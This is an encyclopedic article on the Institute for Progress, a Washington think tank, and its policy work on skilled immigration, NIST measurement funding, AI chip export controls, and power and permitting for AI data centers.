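# The Institute for Progress and its policy on AI chips, skilled immigration, data centers and AI security

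## The institute, its origins and the policy terms it uses

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on American science and technology policy. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it in January 2022 and lead it as co-chief executives. Its staff want the United States to build faster, admit more skilled immigrants and get better results from its research money. On AI, they want to speed up construction of data centers and power plants at home and tighten limits on the sale of AI chips abroad, especially to China, two positions that often come from different groups.

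In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from August 2026, the Institute for Progress made 23 recommendations about AI systems that do the research behind better AI systems. Two are for Congress and the Commerce Department to close gaps in the controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Two others are for Congress to increase electrical capacity and make data centers easier to build. All four appear under the same heading, about extending the American lead in AI. On this argument, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is what matters, and it rises both when the United States builds data centers and when controls limit China's computing power. Because AI chips are scarce, every chip sent to China is also one that an American organization cannot install.

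The institute's support for export licenses is in some tension with its usual approach. An export license makes a private transaction depend on government permission, and the institute usually wants to remove such requirements. Its origins partly explain why it makes this exception.

### Progress studies and the founding statement

The institute came out of progress studies, a movement that tries to work out what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. The name dates from a 2019 essay in *The Atlantic* by Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen reprinted their definition of progress on the blog Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress* (2019): "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has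 raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. The two wrote that many scholars already studied parts of this, but in fragments. For example, research on how to pick and train talented students is spread across psychometrics, sociology, education research, economics and sports statistics, and researchers in those fields do not necessarily attend the same conferences.

The essay had a practical aim. Collison and Cowen pointed to the reformers who founded or rebuilt MIT, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and other American universities from the 1860s on, and called their work a kind of "progress engineering". *What is Progress Studies?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2019), a sympathetic review, quotes the essay's statement that the field would "concoct policies and prescriptions" and calls such a field possible, though perhaps as an inexact science. Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other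 Merry-Go-Rounds* criticizes the essay as circular, because its plainest claim was that a society that studied progress would get more of it. That is a fair criticism of a proposed discipline, but it matters less for a think tank, which can argue for a faster permit or a better visa without a general theory of progress.

Stapp and Watney had close ties to this world. Both took master's degrees in economics at George Mason and held fellowships at the Mercatus Center there. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney* profile, Watney then worked on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and became director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to the Democratic Party's center. Stapp worked at the Niskanen Center and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) before becoming director of technology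 policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, according to ICLE's *Alec Stapp* profile. Cowen announced their new organization in Marginal Revolution's *Institute for Progress* and mentioned that Emergent Ventures, a grant program he runs, was supporting it.

On January 20, 2022, the two founders of the Institute for Progress set out its program in *Progress Is a Policy Choice*. They said the institute's mission was to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future". Productivity growth had been falling since the 1970s, they wrote, and a subway extension in New York could cost up to 15 times as much per kilometer as one in other cities. They blamed institutions, arguing that over fifty years American government had multiplied the points at which somebody can veto a project and had failed to invest in state capacity, the government's ability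 to carry out its own policies.

Stapp and Watney wanted fewer policy bottlenecks, such as the stricter treatment of geothermal drilling on public land than of drilling for oil and gas. They also wanted policy to act as a catalyst, with more government spending to both push and pull technologies along. Government pushes a technology by paying for research. It pulls one with a prize or an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product if somebody develops it.

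The statement mentions AI only once, as a tool that was revealing the molecular world, and does not mention chip exports. But it does make an argument that bears on them. The founders argued that technology is path dependent, meaning that where and when something first appears affects what it becomes. They concluded that leading companies and laboratories should stay in liberal democracies, whose norms on free speech and censorship will shape the systems the rest of the world adopts. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to care which country is ahead as well as how fast everyone is moving, and the later case for chip controls depends on such a reason.

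The institute's short descriptions of itself no longer include the "safeguarding" half of its mission. In a March 2025 submission to the government, the Institute for Progress (2025) said it worked to "accelerate and shape the direction of" progress. By November 2026, on its home page, it mentioned only accelerating progress. Its work has changed less than this wording, since the same home page featured the August report on the risks of automated AI research.

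### How the institute picks issues and pursues them

The Institute for Progress began with three areas: metascience (the study of how science is funded and organized), immigration and biosecurity. Its *Team* page lists five: metascience, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Most of its AI work falls under emerging technology, though its work on data centers and their power supply also involves infrastructure. The team is small for that range, with 35 people as of the May issue of the institute's monthly newsletter, *IFP Update* (2026).

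The staff use a three-part test to choose issues. The founders took it from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. An issue should be important enough that success would matter, tractable enough that there is a chance of progress now, and neglected, with few other groups already working on it.

The institute's work on immigration shows how it applies this test. A comprehensive reform bill would be important, but Congress has been deadlocked on one for years and many organizations already lobby over it, so the institute looked for smaller changes. In 2022 Stapp and Watney observed that business groups mostly asked for more H-1B visas, the main temporary work visas for jobs that require a degree, which tie a worker to one employer. Few people were working on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, or on a rule that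 admits foreign entrepreneurs. An administration can widen the use of both without a new law, so the institute turned to guidance that an agency could issue.

The founders borrowed the idea of a "Secret Congress" from the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias, in which bills pass because they never attract enough attention to become partisan. They also thought the executive branch arguably mattered more than Congress, since agencies make thousands of significant decisions a year with little publicity. They reasoned that even a small chance of changing a trillion-dollar spending bill is worth a lot of effort. This theory of low-profile influence fits visa guidance rather well, but it fits AI less well by 2026, when presidents, companies and members of Congress argue about the subject in public.

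The institute's staff publish reports, often built around an estimate that others can use. In January 2026, for example, *IFP Update* (2026) reported a calculation by two of the institute's researchers, Jeremy Neufeld and Violet Buxton-Walsh, that ending a payroll-tax exemption for foreign graduates on work permits would raise $27–36 billion over ten years. By May two Republican members of Congress had a bill to end the exemption, and their announcement quoted Neufeld. The staff also send comments to agencies on proposed rules and brief congressional offices. In April 2025 Tim Fist, the institute's director of emerging technology policy, testified before a House committee about the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testimony (Fist, 2025) also described a research partnership in which the institute helps the National Science Foundation improve how it awards grants.

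Staff at the Institute for Progress also look for powers that old statutes already give federal agencies, and work out how an agency could use them to reach a policy goal. This approach is appealing because it does not require winning a vote in Congress. In an early 2025 plan for very large data centers, the institute proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to speed up permits and ease equipment shortages. It took the same approach in an October 2026 report on China. According to the report's subtitle, "existing federal authorities" could double the American lead in AI by the end of 2027.

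The institute says it judges itself by "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. This is the right standard, but it is very hard to check. Neufeld's quotation in the announcement of the tax bill proves that the institute had contact with the bill's sponsors, but not that they would have done nothing without it. Similarly, when a government document resembles an IFP report, the resemblance usually does not prove that the government would have done nothing without the institute.

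### Compute, chips and the agencies involved

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models and to run them for customers. It physically consists of specialized chips in very large data centers, according to a Center for a New American Security report on global AI policy, CNAS (2025). Most AI chips are descended from graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. The Institute for Progress wrote in *Compute in America* (2024), its series on data centers, that the compute used to train leading language models had risen by a factor of one million since 2018, while the basic design of the models had stayed largely the same.

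This growth makes electricity a constraint. One Nvidia B200 chip draws 1,000 watts at its peak, almost as much as an average American household. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips that together drew about 30 megawatts. The data center plan of early 2025 covered sites of at least 5 gigawatts, more than 160 times as much.

Compute also interests policymakers because it is easier to control than knowledge. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, so a government can count them and decide who may buy them. A new training method can spread through a research paper or an engineer who knows it. The institute's whole approach to competition with China depends on this difference.

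The US government decides who may buy AI chips through export controls, rules that require a license to send listed goods or technology abroad or forbid it outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It can restrict a type of product, such as chips above a certain performance level, or restrict sales to particular companies by placing them on its Entity List. BIS first controlled AI chips in 2022, with China as the main target, and in 2023 it extended the controls to another 43 countries, many of them in the Middle East. It also controls chipmaking equipment, the machines a country would need to make such chips itself.

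The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency that develops measurements and standards. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, among other tasks. CAISI's budget was roughly $15 million a year in May 2026, and the Institute for Progress wants it to be at least $84 million.

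The central law in federal permitting is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires an agency to review the environmental effects of a project before approving or funding it. NEPA applies to data centers on federal land and to transmission lines that cross it, but a data center on private land may need no federal approval and therefore no NEPA review. An agency can shorten the process with a categorical exclusion, a finding that a class of actions normally has no significant environmental effect and needs no full review.

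Opponents can also sue over the quality of a review, and a court can order the agency to redo it. Agencies win about 80 percent of these cases, according to a report by Ben Schifman in the February 2026 issue of the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update*. But the cycle of review and litigation can last for years, so a lawsuit can badly harm a project even if the opponents lose.

### Orders, rules and statutes

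The institute's proposals take different legal forms, and the form largely determines how long a success lasts.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can take effect at once, but it has to rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety on the first day of his second term in January 2025. A document like the AI Action Plan is weaker than an order because it sets out what the White House wants but leaves agencies to find the authority and the money.

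An agency issues a rule, or regulation, under a power Congress has given it, and the rule binds companies and individuals directly. For most rules, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final version with its reasons. It must follow the same steps to repeal the rule. This usually takes many months, and people who object can go to court. Congress has exempted export controls from most of this procedure, so BIS can tighten or loosen them quickly. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the number of advanced chips that data centers in many countries could receive. The Commerce Department announced in May, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule.

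A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. It is the hardest of the three to get and to undo, since repeal takes another statute. This is why the institute often addresses the same request to BIS and to Congress. BIS could immediately restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China under its existing powers. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill the institute supports, would codify such restrictions, or write them into law, so that a later administration could not drop them on its own.

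Even when a statute creates a duty, Congress may not fund it, and an agency may not enforce its own rules. In August 2026 the institute complained that the government was choosing not to apply existing limits on foreign factories, such as those of TSMC and Samsung, that might make AI chips for Chinese front companies.

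## First AI positions, 2022 to 2024: immigration and federal measurement

The Institute for Progress worked on visas for AI researchers before it worked on chips or data centers. Some of its staff were already looking for immigration rules that an agency could change without Congress, and people who build AI were an obvious group to help. Its interest in how the government funds research also led it to ask whether federal agencies could measure what AI systems do. These were its main AI positions until 2024, and neither called for new regulation of AI companies.

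### Foreign-born researchers and founders

American AI depends heavily on immigrants. According to institute research cited by Lawfare, 60 percent of the US companies on the "AI 50", *Forbes*'s list of promising AI startups, had at least one immigrant founder. Six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, were born outside the United States.

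The share is also high among people in training. According to a figure cited by Engine, an advocacy group for startups, 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-relevant fields are international students. Two-thirds of postdoctoral researchers in engineering and in computer and information science come from abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent* (2024).

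These numbers are good evidence of dependence, but they don't measure how many more people would come or stay under easier visa rules. The *Forbes* figure is weaker evidence because the list is one magazine's selection, and a company with four founders counts even if only one is an immigrant. The figures on students and postdocs matter more for policy because they are already in the country and usually need a different visa to stay.

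### Three routes through existing law

On January 21, 2022, the day after its founding statement appeared, the institute responded to visa changes the Biden administration had announced that morning. One concerned the O-1A, a form of the O-1 visa that has no annual cap and lasts three years at a time. An applicant needs either a major international prize or evidence on three of eight criteria, such as publishing scholarly articles or judging other people's work. According to the institute's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Latest Actions to Attract Stem Talent* (2022), applicants were so unsure what counted that a typical petition could run to 400 or 500 pages.

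US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these petitions, kept the eight criteria and published examples of what satisfies them. For example, peer review for a journal counts as judging, and founding a startup can count as a critical role. The examples are probably most helpful to people who already qualified but thought applying was too risky.

The institute wanted USCIS to go further. The agency had written the eight criteria itself, so it could rewrite them. The institute credited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, with the idea of widening the definition to include more AI talent. Two immigration lawyers, Mehta and Paszko (2022), argued in *USCIS Guidance Enabling STEM Graduates to Obtain O-1 Extraordinary Visas* that the new O-1A guidance should apply equally to the EB-1, the green card for people of extraordinary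 ability.

Schedule A is a list of occupations for which the Labor Department has already found that no qualified US workers are available and that hiring foreign workers will not harm the pay and conditions of similar workers. For most other employer-sponsored green cards, the employer must obtain these findings for each job by advertising it in newspapers and with a state agency, then waiting for the department to process the case. The Institute for Progress estimated that this takes at least 12 to 15 months. Schedule A's shortage group had shrunk to nurses and physical therapists, and the department had not updated it since 1991.

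In December 2023 the institute proposed a formula for updating Schedule A, the federal list of shortage occupations. Its Help Wanted Index combines ten indicators, including wage growth, unemployment and job postings per worker, and ranks about 400 occupational categories by how likely they are to face a shortage. Using recent data, the institute identified 28 occupations, which accounted for about 6 percent of applications under the labor-market test. The total number of green cards would stay the same, because Congress sets it. The additions the institute highlighted included physicists, electrical engineers, surgeons and nurse practitioners, but no programmers or other computing workers, so the proposal was only loosely connected to AI.

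The J-1 exchange visitor visa admits researchers, students and trainees. Under a 1970 law, visitors must spend two years at home before seeking a green card or certain work visas if their home country "clearly" requires their skills. The State Department decides which fields each country needs and publishes them in the Exchange Visitor Skills List. The 2009 list included every field of engineering for China, so the two-year rule applied to Chinese engineers who came on J-1 visas for research.

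*Expelling Excellence* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2024) gave the first published estimate of how many people this affected. Two of the three worked at the institute. They matched visa records to the list and estimated that it affected 35,000 to 44,000 skilled visitors in an average year. They gave a range because the list names narrow subfields for some countries, while their records had only broad ones. They had complete data for five countries, including China and India, and their method came close to the true numbers for those countries.

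They also disputed the rule's purpose of protecting poor countries from losing skilled workers. The restrictions fell more heavily on relatively advanced economies than on the poorest ones. And the chance to emigrate can lead more people to train. In one study they cited, American demand for nurses led to nine additional licensed nurses in the Philippines for each one who moved to the United States.

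### Biden's AI order and what survived it

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Most of it concerned the safety and use of AI systems, but section 5.1, in the text printed by the Federal Register (2023), dealt with attracting talent and covered all three routes. The instructions differed in strength:

- The Department of Homeland Security, which includes USCIS, had 180 days to review the O-1A, EB-1 and other routes and start any changes its secretary thought necessary.
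- The Labor Department had 45 days to publish a request for information about shortage occupations, as a step toward "considering" updates to Schedule A.
- The State Department had 120 days to "consider" new criteria for the skills list.

The State Department made the clearest change, although its instruction was the weakest. It sent a draft to the White House for review in March 2024 and published it that December as the *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024). A country now stays on the list if its income per person, adjusted for local prices, is below $7,500. Between $7,500 and $15,000, it stays only if it is small or has lost many people to emigration. The Institute for Progress (2024) counted 45 countries that remained and 37 that came off, including China, India and South Korea. The change also freed visitors from those 37 countries who were already subject to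 the old requirement.

USCIS issued *Updated Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability* on January 8, 2025, twelve days before Biden left office. The guidance added examples of evidence for people in critical and emerging technologies and explained that a company owned by the applicant may file the petition, which helps founders. The Labor Department published its request and collected comments into May 2024, but it does not appear to have issued a new Schedule A list.

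On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Donald Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

Revoking the AI order removed the instruction to make the visa changes, but the changes stayed in place because they rest on immigration law. The State Department's *Exchange Visitor Skills List* page applies the 2024 list, and a guide from the Institute for Progress treats the 2022 and 2025 O-1A guidance as current. An administration that wants fewer foreign workers can use the same kind of agency power, as the later H-1B fees and wage rules showed.

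The best evidence of the institute's influence concerns Schedule A, the route where the least happened. The institute's records include a joint letter of June 28, 2023, asking the acting labor secretary to update the list, four months before Biden ordered the request for information. Four senators and large technology companies had made similar appeals. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Suggestions for Modernizing Schedule A* (2024), the center's comments to the department, called the institute's index a "rigorous proof of concept".

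The institute signed a joint letter to USCIS about the O-1A in June 2024, and USCIS issued new guidance about seven months later. But Biden had already ordered the review, and the commission on AI had proposed a broader O-1 before the institute existed. One of the institute's own immigration specialists, Nice, has traced recent proposals on skilled immigration to the national security community.

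The State Department's changes to the skills list partly resemble the plan promoted in *Expelling Excellence*. The paper cannot have prompted the department's draft, which had gone to the White House six months before the paper came out. The plan, by Michael Clemens and William Kerr, an economist at Harvard Business School, sorted countries by income, size and emigration, as the department did. It also narrowed the fields, and for a country like China it started from a short list of specialized health jobs. The department left the fields unchanged and removed China from the list entirely. The Federation of American Scientists had also called the list obsolete. The institute contributed as one of several groups pushing for changes like these, and it provided estimates that reporters could cite.

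### The objection on behalf of US workers

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, opposed a longer Schedule A. It argued that employers who cannot find staff should raise pay, improve conditions or train people, and that a listing lets them avoid doing so. In the *EPI comment on DOL's RFI regarding Schedule A modernization* (2024), it noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had received the most approvals under the labor-market test in fiscal 2023. Each had announced more than 10,000 layoffs over three years, and all four belonged to a coalition lobbying for a longer list. Meta and Apple had also settled government cases that accused them of discouraging US applicants for such jobs. American colleges awarded 108,500 computing degrees in 2022, up from about 51,000 in 2013.

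This is strong evidence against taking an employer's word that there is a shortage. The Institute for Progress largely agreed, and it built its index from labor-market data so that the department would not need employers' testimony. It also argued that the existing test is poor, since few companies really recruit professionals through newspaper advertisements. Most people who get these green cards already work in the United States on temporary visas, as the Economic Policy Institute also acknowledged.

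The two think tanks disagree about what rising wages mean. The Help Wanted Index treats fast wage growth as a sign of shortage, which helps put an occupation on the list. The Economic Policy Institute sees it as the way a market ends a shortage, a process that listing the occupation would interrupt. The Institute for Progress can answer this objection well for surgeons, who take many years to train, but less well for jobs that people can enter quickly. The index's results also depend on judgment. In *Create Your Own Data-Driven Update to Schedule A* (2024), the Institute for Progress admitted to "hard choices" about how to weigh the indicators and where to set the cutoff, and released an app that lets users change both.

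The Economic Policy Institute instead proposed shortening the delays by adding staff and keeping the test. It called a wait of nearly 13 months "unconscionable", but attributed it to underfunding of the responsible office, whose budget had fallen by 3.9 percent after inflation since 2012 while its workload grew by 49 percent.

Another objection is that these routes let an administration change immigration policy while Congress is deadlocked. But Congress delegated these powers by law, directing the secretary of state to designate countries and the labor secretary to certify shortages. This defense is stronger for Schedule A, which redistributes a fixed number of green cards, than for the O-1A, where easier guidance can raise the number of people admitted. The State Department also skipped public comment on the skills list, arguing that a public dispute with foreign governments over their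 designations would damage relations. As a result, American workers and employers lost their chance to object. The institute wrote in January 2022 that the most important changes would need Congress.

### Measurement before regulation

Caleb Watney testified on AI risk management before the House science committee on October 18, 2023. In the *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney* (2023), he asked for research funding and better ways to spend it. He did not propose licensing, liability or mandatory testing for AI models.

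Companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so Watney had to explain why the government should add to it. The explanation was a market failure. Companies earn money from more capable models and much less from understanding how those models reach decisions. They also tend to publicize the benchmarks, or standard tests, on which their own models look best. Watney wanted the government to fund four neglected areas:

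- **Interpretability**, the study of how a model produces its outputs, perhaps on the scale of the Human Genome Project.
- **Defensive cybersecurity**, including ways to keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) encrypted even while it runs.
- **Benchmarks and evaluations**, with public rankings like those that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs for face recognition.
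- **Privacy-preserving machine learning**, which lets developers train models without direct access to sensitive data.

The cybersecurity item was already linked to China policy. Anthropic's chief executive had said that a state determined to steal the company's model weights would succeed. Watney pointed out that a theft would undercut the export controls, because China could get the finished model without the chips.

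To spend the money well, Watney suggested computing power for academics through a National AI Research Resource, shared access to models for outside testers, and joint funding with AI companies. OpenAI had started a $1 million grant program for defensive cybersecurity, which Watney called "orders of magnitude too small". Watney also wanted Congress to push agencies to use flexible contracting powers they already had but were reluctant to try.

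Watney's plan put measurement first because "governance is downstream of technological feasibility". A law that bans models with some dangerous ability does little if nobody can test for that ability. But feasibility also depends on law, since companies invest more in testing once they have to pass a test. Legislators could also keep funding measurement for years to avoid a decision. The plan did not address this, though it did not rule out later regulation.

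Some of what Watney asked for soon happened. Biden's order, signed twelve days later, gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot of the research resource. Watney's testimony deserves little credit for this, because a federal task force had already recommended the resource and the House committee was already considering it. In November the vice president announced the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, and a consortium of outside members followed in February 2024, according to a timeline from NIST (2024).

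### A foundation for NIST

NIST now had the job of measuring AI but little money to do it. Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* reported that earmarks had left almost $100 million less for the agency's core programs. In June 2024 the Institute for Progress argued that Congress should create a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST. Congress had set up seven such foundations for research agencies since the 1980s. On average they had raised $67 for every federal dollar spent on running them, though that ratio doesn't measure what the money achieved.

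For AI, the main advantage of a foundation supporting NIST was speed. Congress funds NIST a year at a time, so lawmakers have to guess what AI systems will be able to do more than a year ahead. The institute cited a June 2021 forecast in which a panel expected AI to reach 50 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by 2025, but AI reached that score in 11 months. A foundation could pay for emergency tests when a new ability appeared, offer fellowships with salaries closer to industry pay, and run prizes for benchmarks harder than multiple-choice questions.

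Donors to the foundation may want something in return. The institute described how the National Football League backed out of a $16 million commitment to brain injury research after the National Institutes of Health chose a grantee the league did not favor. With AI the problem could be worse, because the companies with the most money to give also make the models that NIST tests. The institute recommended strict policies, careful hiring and clear boundaries with donors. The bill it supported, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, would bar the foundation's board members and staff from decisions in which they had a financial interest, and require annual audits and disclosure of donors. It would also authorize $1.5 million a year for five years to run the foundation.

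The institute joined this campaign when it was already under way. NIST had noted the value of foundations in a 2019 report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*. The House science committee had passed the bill before the institute's paper appeared, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House* (2024). The bill did not become law in that Congress. Sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers on April 1, 2025, and congress.wiki's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* page lists no progress after that day. Without a foundation, NIST's AI testers still depended on annual appropriations, and the institute later asked Congress to increase their budget.

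## Compute in America, 2024 to early 2025: power and permits for data centers

In June 2024, the Institute for Progress began *Compute in America*, its series on data centers. In the first part, *How to Build an AI Data Center*, Brian Potter explained how these buildings work and why electricity was becoming the main limit on them. In October, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, the institute's director of infrastructure policy, estimated how much power AI would need. They followed with a policy plan on February 3, 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

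The Institute for Progress set three goals for the series: build the data centers in the United States, use their demand for power to develop new energy technologies, and speed up work on the security of AI models. Under the plan, the government would help companies get power and permits faster, and in return the companies would protect their models from theft.

### Why a training cluster needs gigawatts

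In October 2024 Fist and Datta wrote that the compute used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year for 15 years. A developer can achieve some of that growth without a bigger cluster (a group of computers that work on the same job) by training for longer or keeping the chips busier. OpenAI did both with GPT-4, which took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, though its cluster was only six times as fast. Training lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips ran at 33 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 20 percent.

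Those savings run out quickly. Fist and Datta estimate that perfect use of the chips would reduce the speed a cluster needs by a factor of 2.5. Longer training could reduce it by another factor of 4.4, but beyond about 14 months a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and software. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers would use up the combined factor of 11 in 18 months (5 to the power of 1.5 is about 11), and then clusters would have to grow.

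The series gives enough figures to work out how many chips one gigawatt can run. For Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2024:

- A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The chip itself uses 700 watts, and the rest of the server uses the remainder.
- Servers draw about 80 percent of their maximum on average, which brings the figure down to 1,020 watts.
- Cooling and other building equipment add about 30 percent, for a total of 1,326 watts.
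- One gigawatt is a billion watts, so it can run about 750,000 of these chips.

Newer chips draw more power. Potter gave 120 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's GB200 system. With the same 30 percent overhead, one gigawatt can run about 460,000 of these chips at full load. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters of 2030 to have a million or more chips and to draw about 5 gigawatts. That is up to 5 kilowatts per chip, more than twice the GB200 figure, so they were assuming either chips that draw much more power or well over a million chips. The 5 gigawatts also matched a press report about a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning for 2028.

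Electricity is still a small part of the cost. A data center cost about $45,000 per H100 to build, or $11,250 a year over the chip's four-year life, while the power for that chip cost about $550 a year. Expensive electricity therefore costs a company much less than idle chips do, so the institute focused on "firm" power, which is available around the clock, and worried more about delay than price.

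### The 2024 forecast and what happened

Fist and Datta estimated that AI data centers worldwide used about 10 gigawatts in 2024 and would need another 130 by 2030. They started from the 4.8 million AI chips produced in 2023, assumed that production would grow by 50 percent a year and that a quarter of the chips would go out of use each year, and applied power figures like those above. The US Energy Information Administration expected American generation to grow by only 30 gigawatts over the same period. Fist and Datta concluded that, if these trends continued, most new AI capacity would have to go abroad.

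The forecast was rough. They wrote that production would reach about 40 million chips a year by 2030, but 4.8 million growing at 50 percent a year reaches 82 million. They also printed four lower estimates. Under the lowest, Goldman Sachs' 20 gigawatts, the United States could in principle have powered the whole world's growth in AI. Potter had warned in June against simple extrapolation, since American data centers used about as much energy in 2017 as in 2007 even though internet traffic had multiplied. But he thought most of the easy savings were gone, because the best data centers already used only about 10 percent of their electricity for cooling and other overhead.

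Spending in 2026 suggests that the high estimates were closer. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published in June (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on compute clusters that year. At the series' old H100 prices, a gigawatt costs about $34 billion, so that sum would buy about 20 gigawatts in one year. Goldman Sachs had expected 20 gigawatts over six years. The comparison is rough, because prices have changed and some of the money goes to unfinished sites.

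The prediction about location has been less accurate so far. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States dominated the buildout, with almost three-quarters of the world total as of May 2025. Capacity added later in the decade could still go mostly abroad, but companies evidently found more power in the United States than the 2024 comparison implied.

### What slows down the power supply

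A company can have a new data center running within a year, but the power infrastructure for it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. The series described several causes of the delay.

**Generation.** The forecast of 30 gigawatts by 2030 meant adding about 5 gigawatts a year, while China had added an average of 50 a year since 2010. Much of the new American capacity was solar and wind, which need storage to run a data center at night. Companies could keep old coal plants open, but they pollute heavily. A gas plant takes about three years to build, and a large reactor takes far longer. The most recent American nuclear project, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, finished seven years late and $17 billion over budget.

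The institute's favorite long-term option was enhanced geothermal power. A company drills into hot rock, fractures it and pumps water through the cracks to collect heat for a turbine. One injection well and two production wells yield about 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells. American oil and gas companies had drilled far more wells than that in each major shale region over five years. But the technology was unproven at scale, and the pilot project of Fervo, a leading company, produced just 3.5 megawatts.

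American companies built around 4,000 miles of new transmission lines in 2013 and about 500 miles a year a decade later. A new line takes ten years on average, partly because every jurisdiction along the route has to approve it. In a May 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, Datta described the Cardinal-Hickory line, which entered its first regulatory process in 2014 and had its main approvals by 2020. Lawsuits then delayed completion until 2024.

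**Interconnection** is the process of getting permission to connect a power plant or a large electricity user to the grid. Nearly 12,000 energy projects were waiting in 2024, with more generating capacity than all existing American power plants combined. Developers usually withdraw more than 70 percent of such projects, because the waits are long and grid upgrades can add 50 to 100 percent to the cost of the plant. Data centers face similar delays when a utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load. Developers who wanted to convert a closed tile factory in Oregon into a data center decided to build their own power source to avoid the delay.

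**Equipment.** Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are often custom-built, and the wait for one had grown to between one and two years. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A gas plant takes three years to build, and would take longer if its turbine did not arrive in that time.

An agency reviews a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) at one of three levels. If it has a categorical exclusion for that kind of project, it can finish in weeks. Otherwise it usually writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, the agency has to compare alternatives and take public comments for an environmental impact statement, which often takes years. The level of review matters more than whether NEPA applies, since agencies used exclusions for over 99.5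 percent of federal highway projects in fiscal 2022.

NEPA requires the agency to study and disclose the damage a project may do, while limits on that damage come from other laws, such as the Clean Water Act. Datta argued that timelines are long mainly because the threat of lawsuits over these studies leads agencies to keep adding analysis to protect themselves in court.

A data center on private land needs local zoning approval even when it needs no NEPA review. If it buys power from the grid, it also faces the interconnection process and any shortage of transmission lines. A company that generates its own power on site, or "behind the meter", can avoid most grid delays, and Fist and Datta recommended this in October 2024 as the fastest route. But the company still has to find turbines, and some states regulate large private power plants as utilities. On federal land, a company avoids many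 state and local land-use rules but has to go through NEPA review.

Much of the legal detail in the institute's plan is about NEPA. Those parts would help projects on federal land and power plants with federal loans, but would do little for an ordinary data center on private land.

### Special Compute Zones

In the February 2025 plan, the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Fist and Datta had briefly suggested the idea in October 2024. They argued that a training cluster does not need to be near its users, so the government can choose places where power is easiest to build.

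The president would first appoint an AI data center "czar" to coordinate the agencies. The czar would lead a review of possible sites, including federal land, nuclear plants and old coal plants, which already have transmission lines. An existing Energy Department program could lend money to convert the coal plants. The review would also look for land disturbed by earlier construction, because some projects there qualify for categorical exclusions.

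The plan then relied on the Defense Production Act. Under Title I, the president can require a manufacturer to fill certain orders before others, so a data center could move to the front of the line for turbines and transformers. Under Title III, the government can offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. The act lets the president use Title III "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and the institute thought this might allow agencies to shorten or waive NEPA review. It also listed other possible shortcuts: NEPA's emergency procedures, its protections for classified information, and a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act.

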